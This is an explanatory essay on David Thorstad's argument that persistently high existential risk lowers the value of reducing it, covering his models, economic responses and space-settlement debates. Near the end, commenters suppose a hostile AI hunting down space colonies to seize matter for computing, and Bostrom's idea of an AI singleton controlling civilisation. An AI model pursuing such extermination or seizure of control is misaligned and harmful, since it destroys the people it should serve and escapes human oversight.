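# David Thorstad's critique of the time of perils hypothesis and what it means for claims that the present is pivotal

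## What Thorstad argues, and against whom

The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that humanity runs a high risk of destroying itself now, but that the risk will become low if humanity survives this period. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that much of the case for putting the prevention of human extinction above other good causes depends on this hypothesis, and that nobody has given good enough reasons to believe it.

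In *High Risk, Low Reward*, a post for Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Thorstad argues that if the risk of human extinction is high and stays high, reducing it this century is less valuable than if the risk were low. A civilisation that escapes this century's dangers must face equally bad ones in the next century and the one after, so saving it now gains it rather little time. At a risk of 20% in every century, the whole future is worth, in expectation, only about four centuries like the present one. Thorstad is arguing against the apparent truism that the likelier a catastrophe is, the more it is worth preventing. On that view, people who think humanity may well die out this century should put the highest value on reducing the danger, and anyone who wants to play that value down should argue that the danger is small. He concludes that, unless someone can explain why the risk will fall, many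 people on both sides have been making their opponents' case.

### Extinction, the far future and the estimates

The dispute goes back to a 1984 thought experiment in which Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Parfit held that the second would be many times worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild, while the second would also prevent every life that might have come later. Philosophers who followed Parfit built a research programme on existential risk from this idea. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, the revised version of the 2022 paper, uses Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will go extinct prematurely, or will permanently and drastically lose its potential for a good future. This excludes a terrible war followed by recovery, but a permanent worldwide tyranny might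 count even if humanity survived under it.

In his models, Thorstad sets aside such non-extinction cases and treats every existential catastrophe as the end of all value. He says in a footnote that many natural ways of relaxing this assumption would not make reducing existential risk more important, but he does not work through them.

Longtermism is the view that making the far future go well is a central moral priority. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have given a strong version of it, which is about what would be best. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and most of its benefit falls there. Longtermists often propose reducing existential risk as a concrete way to improve the far future. Many of them also accept what Thorstad calls the astronomical value thesis,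 the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. Because the thesis is about what people can do now, someone can accept that the future is enormously valuable but reject the thesis if they doubt that any present action does much to secure that future.

Existential risk pessimism is the view that existential risk this century is very high. Thorstad uses 20% as an illustrative figure and cites three estimates to show that serious people hold such views. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. The astronomer Martin Rees gave even odds for the collapse of civilisation by the same date.

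These figures measure different things. Only the conference median is limited to extinction, the one outcome included in the models. Ord's figure also covers permanent ruin short of extinction, and the kind of collapse Rees had in mind need not be permanent. Thorstad takes a figure like 20% from his opponents to see what follows from it, but he does not believe it himself. In *Blog update* (Thorstad 2023), he says he is sceptical that humanity faces high existential risk at all.

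### The argument

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined in *Pale Blue Dot* the same story playing out on many planets. Life evolves, then intelligence, then technology, and the inhabitants discover that knowledge of nature can save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations put limits on themselves and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

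Thorstad turns the image into a hypothesis with two quantities. The perilous period, N, is the number of centuries for which risk stays high. The post-peril risk, r_l, is the risk per century after that. *Charting the precipice*, a report by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has also modelled the question, defines the hypothesis in essentially the same way. It says that risk is high now and will fall to very low levels if humanity survives the perilous period. A person can accept this hypothesis and still expect humanity not to survive that period. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving a perilous period of two centuries, but only about an 11% chance of surviving one of ten.

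With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. If existential risk is high and does not later fall, the best available ways of reducing it today do not have astronomical value.
2. The best way to combine high risk today with astronomical value is to suppose that the perilous period is short and that risk afterwards is very low.
3. The arguments for supposing this are weak.
4. So people who think existential risk is high have, as things stand, poor grounds for the astronomical value thesis.

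The premises need different kinds of support. The premise that lasting high risk undercuts astronomical value follows arithmetically from some assumptions about how value grows and how far into the future an action can lower risk. To support the premise that a short peril is the best repair, Thorstad tries three alternatives: counting reductions in percentage points instead of proportions, letting later centuries be worth more than this one, and letting a single action cut the risk in all centuries at once. He finds that none of them gives the pessimist the repair she needs. The Practical Ethics post calls the time of perils the only viable way out, while the paper calls it the best one. The paper's wording is safer because a search through alternatives can always miss one.

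Thorstad's premise that the case for a fall in risk is weak rests on his assessment of three arguments in the papers: that humanity will grow wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, and that settling other planets will protect the species. He leaves out a fourth, that advanced artificial intelligence will end the danger, because he says it raises too many questions for one paper. His conclusion therefore holds only for people who are not already persuaded by the fourth argument, and many pessimists already accept it.

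The pessimist also needs risk to fall very far from its present level. On Thorstad's figures, even a risk of 1% per century after the peril is too high. People may get better at handling dangerous technology, but that alone doesn't support a fall of the required size.

Thorstad's argument is directed at people who hold both pessimism about existential risk and the astronomical value thesis, including Ord and many other longtermists. Ord does not contradict himself, because he expects the danger to pass, but Thorstad questions whether he has good enough reason to expect this. The argument does not affect someone who thinks existential risk is low and reducing it is enormously valuable. Nor does it affect someone who wants to prevent pandemics or nuclear war for the sake of people now alive. Thorstad allows that some measures may be cheap enough to justify on that basis alone, and he has some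 sympathy for Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction.

A longtermist cannot easily dismiss Thorstad's argument by appealing to a difference in ethics. Other critics have questioned the moral theory behind longtermism, for instance by arguing that welfare counts for less the later it comes, or that people may be averse to risk when they try to do good. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad deliberately does neither, because he aims to convince the pessimist on her own terms. He works with expected value, which weighs each outcome by its probability, and his argument is compatible with totalism, the view that a population is better the more total well-being it contains. Totalism gives the far future about as much weight as a theory of population can, because it counts each additional happy life as a gain.

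This choice makes Thorstad's argument harder to defend. In the blog update he says that he accepts, or is sympathetic to, both totalism and fanaticism (the view that a tiny chance of a vast good can outweigh a modest good that is certain). Someone with those sympathies can dismiss the time of perils hypothesis only if it is very unlikely.

### Three claims about when risk is high

Much of the confusion around the argument comes from running together three claims:

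- Existential risk is high this century.
- Existential risk is high in this century and in every century after it.
- Existential risk is high now and will fall.

The estimates from Ord and from the Oxford conference are evidence only that risk is high this century. They are compatible both with risk staying high and with it falling later. Ord himself clearly doesn't expect the danger to last, since he also gives humanity an even chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Combined with his one-in-six estimate for this century, that leaves a one-in-three chance of catastrophe across all later centuries. If the risk instead stayed at 20% per century, humanity would have about a 1% chance of surviving two thousand years.

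In a version of the argument posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad defined pessimism as the view that "per-century" risk is very high. One reader objected that the estimates he cited covered only the period up to 2100, and doubted that the people who made them expected the average century to be as risky. Thorstad agreed that the term was troublesome. He conceded that pessimism, on the per-century reading, strictly contradicts the time of perils hypothesis, even though many pessimists hold that hypothesis and one lesson of his paper is that they probably should. He had tried defining pessimism by the risk in this century alone, but then he had to keep repeating that the early models assume constant risk, which made the paper clumsy and revealed the solution too early. Readers had complained about both definitions.

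Both papers define pessimism as the view that risk is high this century, while the Practical Ethics post goes back to risk per century. The difference matters because the main result, that pessimism lowers the value of reducing risk, depends on it. Suppose risk is negligible after 2100. Halving a 20% risk this century then adds ten percentage points to humanity's chance of a long future, while halving a 2% risk adds one. Pessimism about this century therefore makes the same proportional cut worth ten times as much, as common sense suggests. Only pessimism about later centuries lowers the value, and the cited estimates don't directly support that.

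In the comments under the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, another reader distinguished three possibilities that cover past risk as well as future risk. Risk may always have been high, it may have risen and will stay high, or it may have risen and will later fall. Hardly anyone can believe the first, because our species is some 300,000 years old and would have had to survive about 3,000 centuries in a row at 20% risk each. So a pessimist has to think that something changed recently, and the usual candidate is technology. Thorstad argues that if new technology explains why risk rose, still more powerful technology might be expected to push it higher, and the pessimist needs to explain why it won't.

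### The hinge of history

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that the present is an especially influential time in history, or the most influential, in the sense that people alive now can greatly affect the long run. Danger could be one source of that influence, but a quiet century could also be a hinge if the values people settled on in it guided civilisation for millennia. MacAskill has written about the hypothesis, but Thorstad mentions it only in a footnote to each paper, as related to the time of perils, and refers readers to Parfit and Andreas Mogensen for discussion. Readers therefore have to infer for themselves what Thorstad's critique implies about the importance of the present.

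### The versions

The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for research on how to do the most good, published the working paper in March 2022, when Thorstad was a research fellow there. He posted a shorter version on the forum on 12 August 2022, according to the forum's reference page *time of perils*. In that version he leaves out the argument from wisdom and states more plainly that his doubts apply only to arguments that don't appeal to artificial intelligence. He then covered the material in nine parts on his own blog, with replies to objections. He first called the blog *Ineffective Altruism*, but renamed it *Reflective Altruism* after readers took the original title for mockery.

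The same institute released the revised paper, *High risk, low reward*, as a working paper in 2023, and it then appeared in the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. Thorstad kept the core models and most of the text. He added a discussion of what the result means for longtermism and for the objection that consequentialism is too demanding, and an appendix on futures in which value grows very fast.

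He also softened the verdict. In the 2022 abstract he called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", whereas in the later abstract he wrote of a "questionable empirical assumption". In the body of both papers he calls the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive", which is milder than his opinion. Thorstad explained in a forum comment that he uses the word so that readers can decide for themselves how badly the arguments fare and what probability to assign as a result.

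## Why constant high risk makes prevention worth less

Thorstad uses a model that Toby Ord devised and Thomas Adamczewski wrote up and extended in 2017. It divides the future into centuries and estimates how many of them humanity can expect to survive.

### The Simple Model

What Thorstad calls the Simple Model rests on three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. The risk of extinction has the same level, r, in every century. After extinction, nothing of value happens. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

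v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% this comes to 4v, and at 0.1% it comes to 999v.

Suppose that someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. The cut raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by fr. Survival is worth v for the present century plus v(1 − r)/r for the future, or v/r in total. The cut is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r.

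When the risk in every century is higher, there is more risk to remove now, but survivors can expect a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, but survivors can expect only five centuries, counting this one. If the risk is 2% per century, halving this century's risk adds one point, and survivors can expect fifty centuries. The expected gain is half a century in both cases.

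So in this model, cutting this century's risk by a given proportion is worth the same however high that risk is. Even removing all of it would be worth only v, the value of one century. Thorstad gives the example of an action that cuts the risk by one trillionth. With eight billion people alive, a trillionth of a century's value is about ten months of one person's life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

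The ceiling is still high by ordinary standards. A 10% cut in risk is worth a tenth of a century for everyone alive, or about 80 billion years of life. That looks small only compared with the figures longtermists use, which often start at 10^16 future lives. Neither version of the paper gives a threshold for astronomical value, but Thorstad clearly considers a gain of five centuries too little.

### Repairs that keep the risk constant

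Comparing equal reductions in percentage points, instead of equal proportions, makes the pessimist's position worse. Lowering the risk from r to r − f is worth fv/r, so a reduction of one point (f = 0.01) is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. A pessimist might still think this comparison fairer, because halving a 20% risk is harder than halving a 2% risk. She could also argue that each point is easier to remove when risk is high, because people have not yet taken the easy precautions. That may be true, but the model covers only the benefits of reducing risk, not the difficulty.

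She might also reject the assumption that all centuries are equally valuable, since later ones may hold more people who live longer and better lives. Under linear growth the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one. Under quadratic growth it is worth a hundred times as much, and under cubic growth a thousand times. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has used cubic growth to represent a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a fixed speed. *High risk, low reward* gives these values for a 10% cut in this century's risk:

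| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

If the value of each century grows over time, reducing risk is worth more, but the increase is far larger for the optimist, because a civilisation facing 20% risk per century is unlikely to survive to the later, more valuable centuries. Under quadratic growth, a pessimist who puts the risk at 20% should value the same proportional cut in risk about 11,000 times less than an optimist who puts it at 0.2%. Under cubic growth, the factor is over a million.

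Such figures are easy to check, because an action that changes only this century's risk raises the chance of reaching every later century in the same proportion. The action is therefore worth a fixed share of the value of the whole future, fr/(1 − r). For a 10% cut (f = 0.1) at 20% risk (r = 0.2), the share is one fortieth. Cubic growth makes the future worth 2,420v, so the cut is worth 60.5v. Thorstad also tries growth with the fourth and fifth powers of time, which makes the same cut worth about 1,085v and 24,000v respectively. Growth that steep is hard to explain, since spreading through three-dimensional space gives only cubic growth.

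Exponential growth, by contrast, can make the expected value of the future infinite despite a constant risk. At 20% risk per century, this happens once value grows by 25% per century, or about 0.22% a year. (The penultimate draft of *High risk, low reward* at one point describes the growth rate as annual, but the formula compounds it by the century.) Thorstad replies that no such growth can continue indefinitely. Income per head, growing at 2.1% a year from $12,000, would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. He also doubts that well-being keeps pace with wealth, since Elon Musk is over a million times richer than Thorstad but not a million times better off. These are good reasons to reject endless exponential growth, but they do not rule out a burst of growth that later stops.

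The last repair is to let an action lower risk for longer than a century. Removing all risk for N centuries is worth Nv. An international institution might last for several centuries, but Thorstad finds it hard to believe that one founded today would still protect people millions of years from now. Even a permanent 10% cut in every century's risk, from 20% to 18%, raises the value of the future only from 4v to about 4.56v, a gain of five-ninths of the value of a century. A 90% cut in every century brings the risk to 2% and gains 45v. In general, cutting risk by a fraction f in every century gains fv/((1 − f)r), so here too pessimism, meaning a higher r, lowers the value of the cut.

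Thorstad tests these repairs one at a time, but they are stronger together. At 20% risk, cutting risk by 10% in every century is worth about 76v with quadratic growth and about 1,450v with cubic growth. But the pessimist then has to believe both that value will keep growing and that something people do now will still be reducing risk in the far future.

### A short time of perils

Risk might instead fall later whether or not anyone acts now. Suppose it stays at r for a perilous period of N centuries and then drops to the post-peril risk, r_l, for good. A cut of f in this century's risk is then worth

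fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe, where V_safe = v(1 − r_l)/r_l.

The part before the plus sign is the gain within the perilous period, which never exceeds fv. The rest is the gain from reaching safety, and Thorstad calls it the crucial factor. The action adds fr to the chance of surviving this century. Humanity must then survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, which it does with probability (1 − r)^(N−1), and if it succeeds it has a future worth V_safe. With r at 20%, a 10% cut has these values:

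| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad gives a figure of 160 centuries for a post-peril risk of 0.1% in the text of both the 2022 working paper and the penultimate draft of its revision. His table and formula give 16 centuries for that risk, and 160 only for a risk of 0.01%. The error favors the time of perils hypothesis by making the required fall in risk look ten times smaller than it is.

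Every extra century of danger multiplies the crucial factor by 0.8, so ten more centuries cut it to about a ninth. A tenfold drop in post-peril risk therefore only just makes up for a perilous period that lasts ten centuries longer. Thorstad illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day but can expect a long and happy life if she survives the dangerous period. She should spend heavily on staying alive if the danger lasts for a weekend. But if it lasts for a year, her chance of surviving is below one in 10^35 whatever she does today, so it makes more sense for her to enjoy the time she has.

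Pessimism about the present raises the value of a cut only if the perilous period is short enough. When post-peril risk is low, the value of a cut rises with the present risk r until r reaches about 1/N, where N is the length of the perilous period in centuries. If N = 2 and the post-peril risk is 0.01%, a 10% cut is worth about 20v when the present risk is 2% and 160v when it is 20%. If N = 20, the same cut is worth about 14v at 2% and only 3v at 20%.

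The value also grows without limit as r_l falls. Thorstad's table stops at 0.01% per century, which gives a safe civilisation an expected life of about a million years. At one in a million per century, the 160v becomes 16,000v. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán extended the model to twenty combinations of risk and growth and proved that the future has a finite expected value in all of them, provided that risk never tends to zero. In a comment headed *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* on the forum version, a reader objected to the report's default floor of 0.01% per year, under which a civilisation that had survived its dangerous period would have about a 10^-43 chance of lasting another million years. Muñoz Morán replied that the same floor gives a 99% chance of surviving any one century, but agreed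 that risk probably won't stay constant over long periods.

Muñoz Morán also found that a second dangerous period reduces the value of cutting risk by only about a quarter. Assumptions about growth in value mattered far more. Under a time of perils, cutting risk was about 11 million times as valuable with cubic growth as with constant value.

### If value jumps and then levels off

Thorstad models only growth that continues forever. Value may be more likely to rise steeply while humanity learns to use more of the energy and matter around it, then level off at a physical limit. One critic has argued that this limit is more than a billion times the value of the present century. When the critic raised this kind of growth, Thorstad granted that he had not explicitly considered it. Muñoz Morán includes a curve of this shape and calls it "exponential with a value cap".

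A simplified version is easy to work out. Suppose that each century is worth v for the next D centuries and Kv from then on, while risk stays at r throughout. A cut of f in this century's risk is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^D + K(1 − r)^D].

At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity has only about a 1.2% chance of lasting 20 centuries. But if the value of each century jumps a billionfold after that point, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is still worth about 1.2 million v, even if risk never falls in later centuries. This is thousands of times more than any value in the time of perils table.

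This is a serious problem for the premise that lasting high risk rules out astronomical value. The premise also needs the assumption that growth includes no very large early jump. Thorstad's other claim, that pessimism lowers the value of prevention, still holds. With the same jump and a risk of 2%, the cut would be worth about 67 million v, so the pessimist has less reason to act than the optimist, though still plenty.

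The value of the cut depends heavily on when the jump comes. If it comes after 50 centuries, the cut is worth about 1,400v. If it comes after 100 centuries, the cut is worth about 0.12v, hardly more than with no jump. Thorstad makes the same point about cubic growth, writing that expansion into space "had better begin soon" if it is to help the pessimist.

Thorstad has two reasons to doubt that a large jump will come early, which he sets out most fully in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). One is that population may shrink. He cites demographers who expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills humanity off. Some people expect groups with large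 families to reverse the decline, but Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, and that children only partly inherit their parents' preference for large families.

The other reason is that settling space may be slow. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that the Earth can support 10^10 people per century and the solar system 10^19, so a billionfold increase in population would mean filling the solar system. Thorstad thinks settlers would have little reason to move on until their new home became crowded. He tests this on Tarsney's model, in which humanity starts spreading between the stars in a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light. If each colony instead takes a thousand years to mature before sending settlers to a star five light-years away, the frontier moves twenty times more slowly. In Tarsney's original model, spending a million dollars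 on preventing extinction beats spending it on global health as long as risk is below about 1.3% per century. The slower frontier lowers that threshold to about 0.15%.

These doubts make an early jump unlikely, but they would have to be very strong to save the premise. Someone who thinks a billionfold jump within 20 centuries has a one-in-a-thousand chance should still value a 10% cut in risk at over 1,000v. The population projections also extend present trends in human fertility, and they have little bearing on digital minds, which Thorstad leaves out of his population estimates. He concedes that a digital population programmed to value expansion might be far more likely than a human one to fill the available space.

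### Background risk in other estimates

In the same paper, Thorstad applies the Simple Model to published estimates of the value of prevention. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie calculated the benefit to society of spending $250 billion on biosecurity, if that cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years, which puts 10^16 life-years at stake. Thorstad objects that this ignores background risk, the risk that humanity dies out in some other way. If total risk is 20% per century, the expected number of future life-years is only 4 × 10^12, or 2,500 times fewer.

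Using the middle of their three estimates of how often a biological catastrophe would happen, Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad includes background risk and gets $7,100 to $20,000, or $35,000 to $100,000 if the spending lowers risk only in this century. He compares this with about $100 for the best global health charities. Pessimism about risk lowers the value of the spending here even without growth because, as in the formula for absolute reduction, the spending removes a fixed amount of biological risk and leaves the rest of the danger in place.

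*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to the paper, argues that prevention would still easily be the better choice if it were worth a hundred times less, but in this example the corrections reduce its value about two-thousandfold. The result depends on how common biological catastrophes are. On the highest of the three estimates, prevention costs $250 to $1,000 per year of life saved, even if the benefit lasts only one century. That is less cost-effective than the best charities but well within what many governments will pay, which is often tens of thousands of dollars per year of life.

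Thorstad makes a related objection to Nick Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom multiplies that reduction by the 10^16 people who could live on Earth over the next billion years. Thorstad points out that the reduction must apply to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. Even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long requires a constant risk below about two in a million per century, about 100,000 times lower than the pessimist's 20%.

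Both corrections assume that the danger lasts. If risk falls to almost nothing after this century, removing a percentage point of risk now lowers the cumulative risk by nearly a full point, and Bostrom's multiplication is roughly right.

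## Reasons to expect risk to fall, and Thorstad's answers

A pessimist who blames new technology for today's high risk has to explain why more powerful technology won't raise it further. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that the pessimist must show that humanity will soon learn to control what it invents. Risk need not rise, since new technology can also make people safer, as vaccines do. But the pessimist needs risk to fall very far and fairly soon, so she has to explain what would cause that fall.

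### Wisdom

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom, and Ord agrees. Bostrom wrote that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Ord treats humanity as a single young agent and hopes it will acquire "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity. This could happen even if individuals became no more virtuous, because a group can have properties that its members lack.

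Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains what wisdom consists of, why it should increase dramatically, or how it would reduce risk quickly. He considers the trends Bostrom describes too modest to reduce risk that fast. He also doubts that governments will become patient enough. Some countries have set up citizens' assemblies or commissioners to represent future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

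Thorstad roughly estimates how much more a united world would value reducing extinction risk. A government that cares only about its own citizens counts only their lives when deciding how much to spend on prevention, whereas a world government would count everyone's. Thorstad says that many countries have at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting them would make reducing risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge. Only India and China have that many people. The estimate is still roughly right for the largest powers, since the United States has about 4%, which makes the factor about 24, but the factor is much larger for smaller countries.

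A bigger problem is that the calculation covers only how much a united world would care about extinction. Unity would also weaken the rivalry that leads states to build dangerous weapons, and the temptation to leave safety efforts to others. Risk could therefore fall by more than a factor of twenty. The effects of different virtues might also multiply. Two that each cut risk twentyfold would take it from 20% per century to 0.05%. Thorstad allows that some virtue, or a combination, might be enough, but says that nobody has argued for this in detail. He is right, and nobody has explained how rival states would unite within a century or two.

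Readers of Thorstad's forum post suggested other ways that risk could fall. One thought that new ways of organising people could produce institutions robust enough to correct their own errors, but considered this far out of reach for now. Another pointed out that engineers routinely cut failure rates by enormous factors, as they have with aircraft. But engineers learn a great deal from crashes, and nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it.

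### Wealth

Economists have proposed a mechanism by which risk could fall as people become richer, even if they don't become wiser. Some believe that pollution follows an "environmental Kuznets curve", rising as a country develops and falling once it is rich. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) argued that existential risk follows a similar curve over time.

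His model divides the economy into a sector that produces consumption goods, C, and one that produces safety, H:

C = A^α × L_c and H = B^α × L_h

risk = d × C^ε / H^β

Here L_c and L_h are the numbers of workers in the consumption and safety sectors, A and B are the levels of technology in those sectors, and α measures how much technology adds to output. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk, β measures how strongly safety output lowers it, and d is a constant. If both exponents are 1 and the sectors have equally good technology, raising the share of workers in safety from 1% to 50% cuts risk by a factor of 99.

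Aschenbrenner proves that under certain conditions, a society that allocates its resources optimally will drive risk exponentially towards zero, although risk may first rise for several centuries. In that case, humanity has a real chance of surviving for billions of years. He also shows that if a larger economy is much more dangerous and the returns to research diminish quickly, it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe.

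Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he objects that the model ties risk to consumption rather than technology. Consumption drives climate change, but pessimists worry mostly about engineered pandemics and AI, dangers that grow with technology. Replacing consumption with technology in the risk equation might change the results, because technology is an input to both sectors.

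He also doubts that moving people and research into safety always makes the world safer. More workers with today's technology cannot remove the danger from large asteroids. That would require a way to deflect them, and Ord, among others, thinks developing one would be a bad idea. Miners and armies would probably use it too, and would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it.

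Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, replaced the old model with one in which technology itself raises risk. They write in a footnote that they believe it withstands Thorstad's criticism. In their model, A is the general level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that policy allows:

C = A × x

risk = d × A^a × x^b

When x is 1, society takes no precautions. A lower x can represent spending on safety or a ban on a dangerous process. In their simulation a is 1 and b is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the risk if x stays the same. If society also halves x, consumption ends up at its original level and risk at half its original level.

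This largely answers the objection that the model attributes the danger to consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show that the curve can still hold if the danger comes from developing new technology. But they have to assume that b is greater than a, meaning a society could always become safer by holding consumption steady and putting all the gains from new technology into safety. If that is false, they say, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. Thorstad's asteroid example is only weak evidence against this assumption, because asteroids are a small part of the danger and x can also represent a ban on deflection technology.

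Another condition is that doubling consumption more than halves the value of a little extra consumption. Otherwise people never become willing to give up enough consumption, and a catastrophe is certain eventually. The economists cite several empirical estimates that satisfy this condition.

In the simulation, risk is now about 0.1% a year and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has roughly a 65% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe of its own making. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the settings to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast. After the peak, risk declines slowly, eventually by about a third per century, and takes some eighteen centuries to reach 0.01% per century. In Thorstad's model, a perilous period this long would leave prevention with little value, because risk stays at 20% per century until the period ends. In the simulation,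 risk is only about 13% over the next hundred years and then shrinks steadily. So the pessimist does not need a sudden drop in risk, as long as all the future risk adds up to a limited amount.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that societies do not allocate resources optimally. Safety from extinction is a global public good, so each country would rather leave the job to others because it gets only a fraction of the benefit it pays for. Politicians also face short election cycles, and pessimists themselves complain that the world has badly neglected existential risk. The new model addresses part of this objection because it allows any discount rate, so its planner need not care much about distant generations. But it still assumes a single planner acting for the whole world, which leaves out free-riding between countries.

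Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if policy is bad enough, faster growth could raise total risk. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from optimal even for people who discount the future at ordinary rates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth are consistent with data. That is some evidence for the curve, but a country that prevents extinction shares the benefit with everyone, unlike someone who buys a safer car and gets most of the benefit personally.

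Thorstad suggests that slowing technology might do more for safety than restraining consumption. In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reply that stagnation is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. They find that total risk is typically lowest at a positive rate of technological growth, which may be high. That is a good reason not to halt technological growth at the present level of danger, but it doesn't show that governments will buy enough safety as they grow richer.

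### Space settlement

A single catastrophe can wipe out a species that lives on one planet. Sagan concluded that every surviving civilisation must spread into space, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that humanity has no other hope of surviving in the long run. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of dying out in a given century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million. But if there is also a 1% chance per century of a catastrophe that destroys all of them, the total risk is at least 1%, however many settlements there are.

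Thorstad accepts that settling other planets would protect humanity against natural disasters, since asteroids or supervolcanoes are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at one in 10,000, against a total risk of one in six, so removing it would eliminate less than a thousandth of the total. Settlement might also help with climate change, but Ord puts that risk at only one in 1,000. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a few colonists on Mars would defeat a machine able to take control of all life on Earth, or that people able to infect everyone on Earth could not get their pathogen to another planet. He grants that a civilisation spread over many light-years might have years to prepare for an approaching danger, but such a civilisation is millennia away.

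Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that only some settlements have to survive. Distance would make war between planets difficult and often pointless, since settlements that hardly interact have little to fight over. Hostile AI or a dangerous ideology could travel as information at the speed of light, but only to people willing to receive it. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and might cut off all communication. Rendall thinks that even ten settlements within the solar system would give a reasonable chance that some would cut themselves off in this way.

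In the comments, one reader objected that an AI trying to kill everyone would not need a receiver, because it could send a probe. A present-day spacecraft takes only about ten years to reach Pluto, and colonies there would be far more fragile than cities on Earth. Rendall answered that an attacker would need a strange motive to hunt down isolated settlements, and that defenders would probably have the advantage over such distances. The reader pointed out that an AI that wanted all available matter for computing would have such a motive. Another commenter noted that life on another planet requires at least today's level of technology. This is a problem for Rendall's suggestion that some settlements might survive by giving up modern technology, at least where people cannot breathe the air.

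In 2022, a reader suggested to Thorstad that the number of colonies could double every century. Thorstad replied that this would mean more than a million colonies within twenty centuries, even though the nearest star beyond the Sun is over four light-years away. The reader answered that asteroids and artificial habitats could hold colonies too, and that about ten colonies might be enough protection against disasters that do not target them all.

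Thorstad agreed that space settlement would help against catastrophes short of extinction, and thought there was a good chance that COVID would not have reached Mars. He said the pessimist worries about stranger cases, such as a virus that spreads unnoticed to everyone before it is activated. Another reader pointed out that much of the danger from engineered pandemics may come from laboratory accidents, in which nobody would be deliberately spreading the pathogen to Mars.

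Rendall's argument makes it more plausible that some people would survive in the long run, and space settlement may protect against pandemics more than Thorstad allows. But the pessimist's argument also requires risk to fall soon. No space colonies exist yet, and any that depended on Earth for spare parts would not survive long without it.

### Advanced AI

In the footnote where he sets the argument from AI aside, Thorstad mentions Bostrom's idea that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. A reader of the forum post argued that any AI able to wipe out people on other planets could also greatly reduce existential risk if it were aligned, meaning that its goals matched what people want. Thorstad replied that the case for the astronomical value thesis may depend largely on what people believe about AI.

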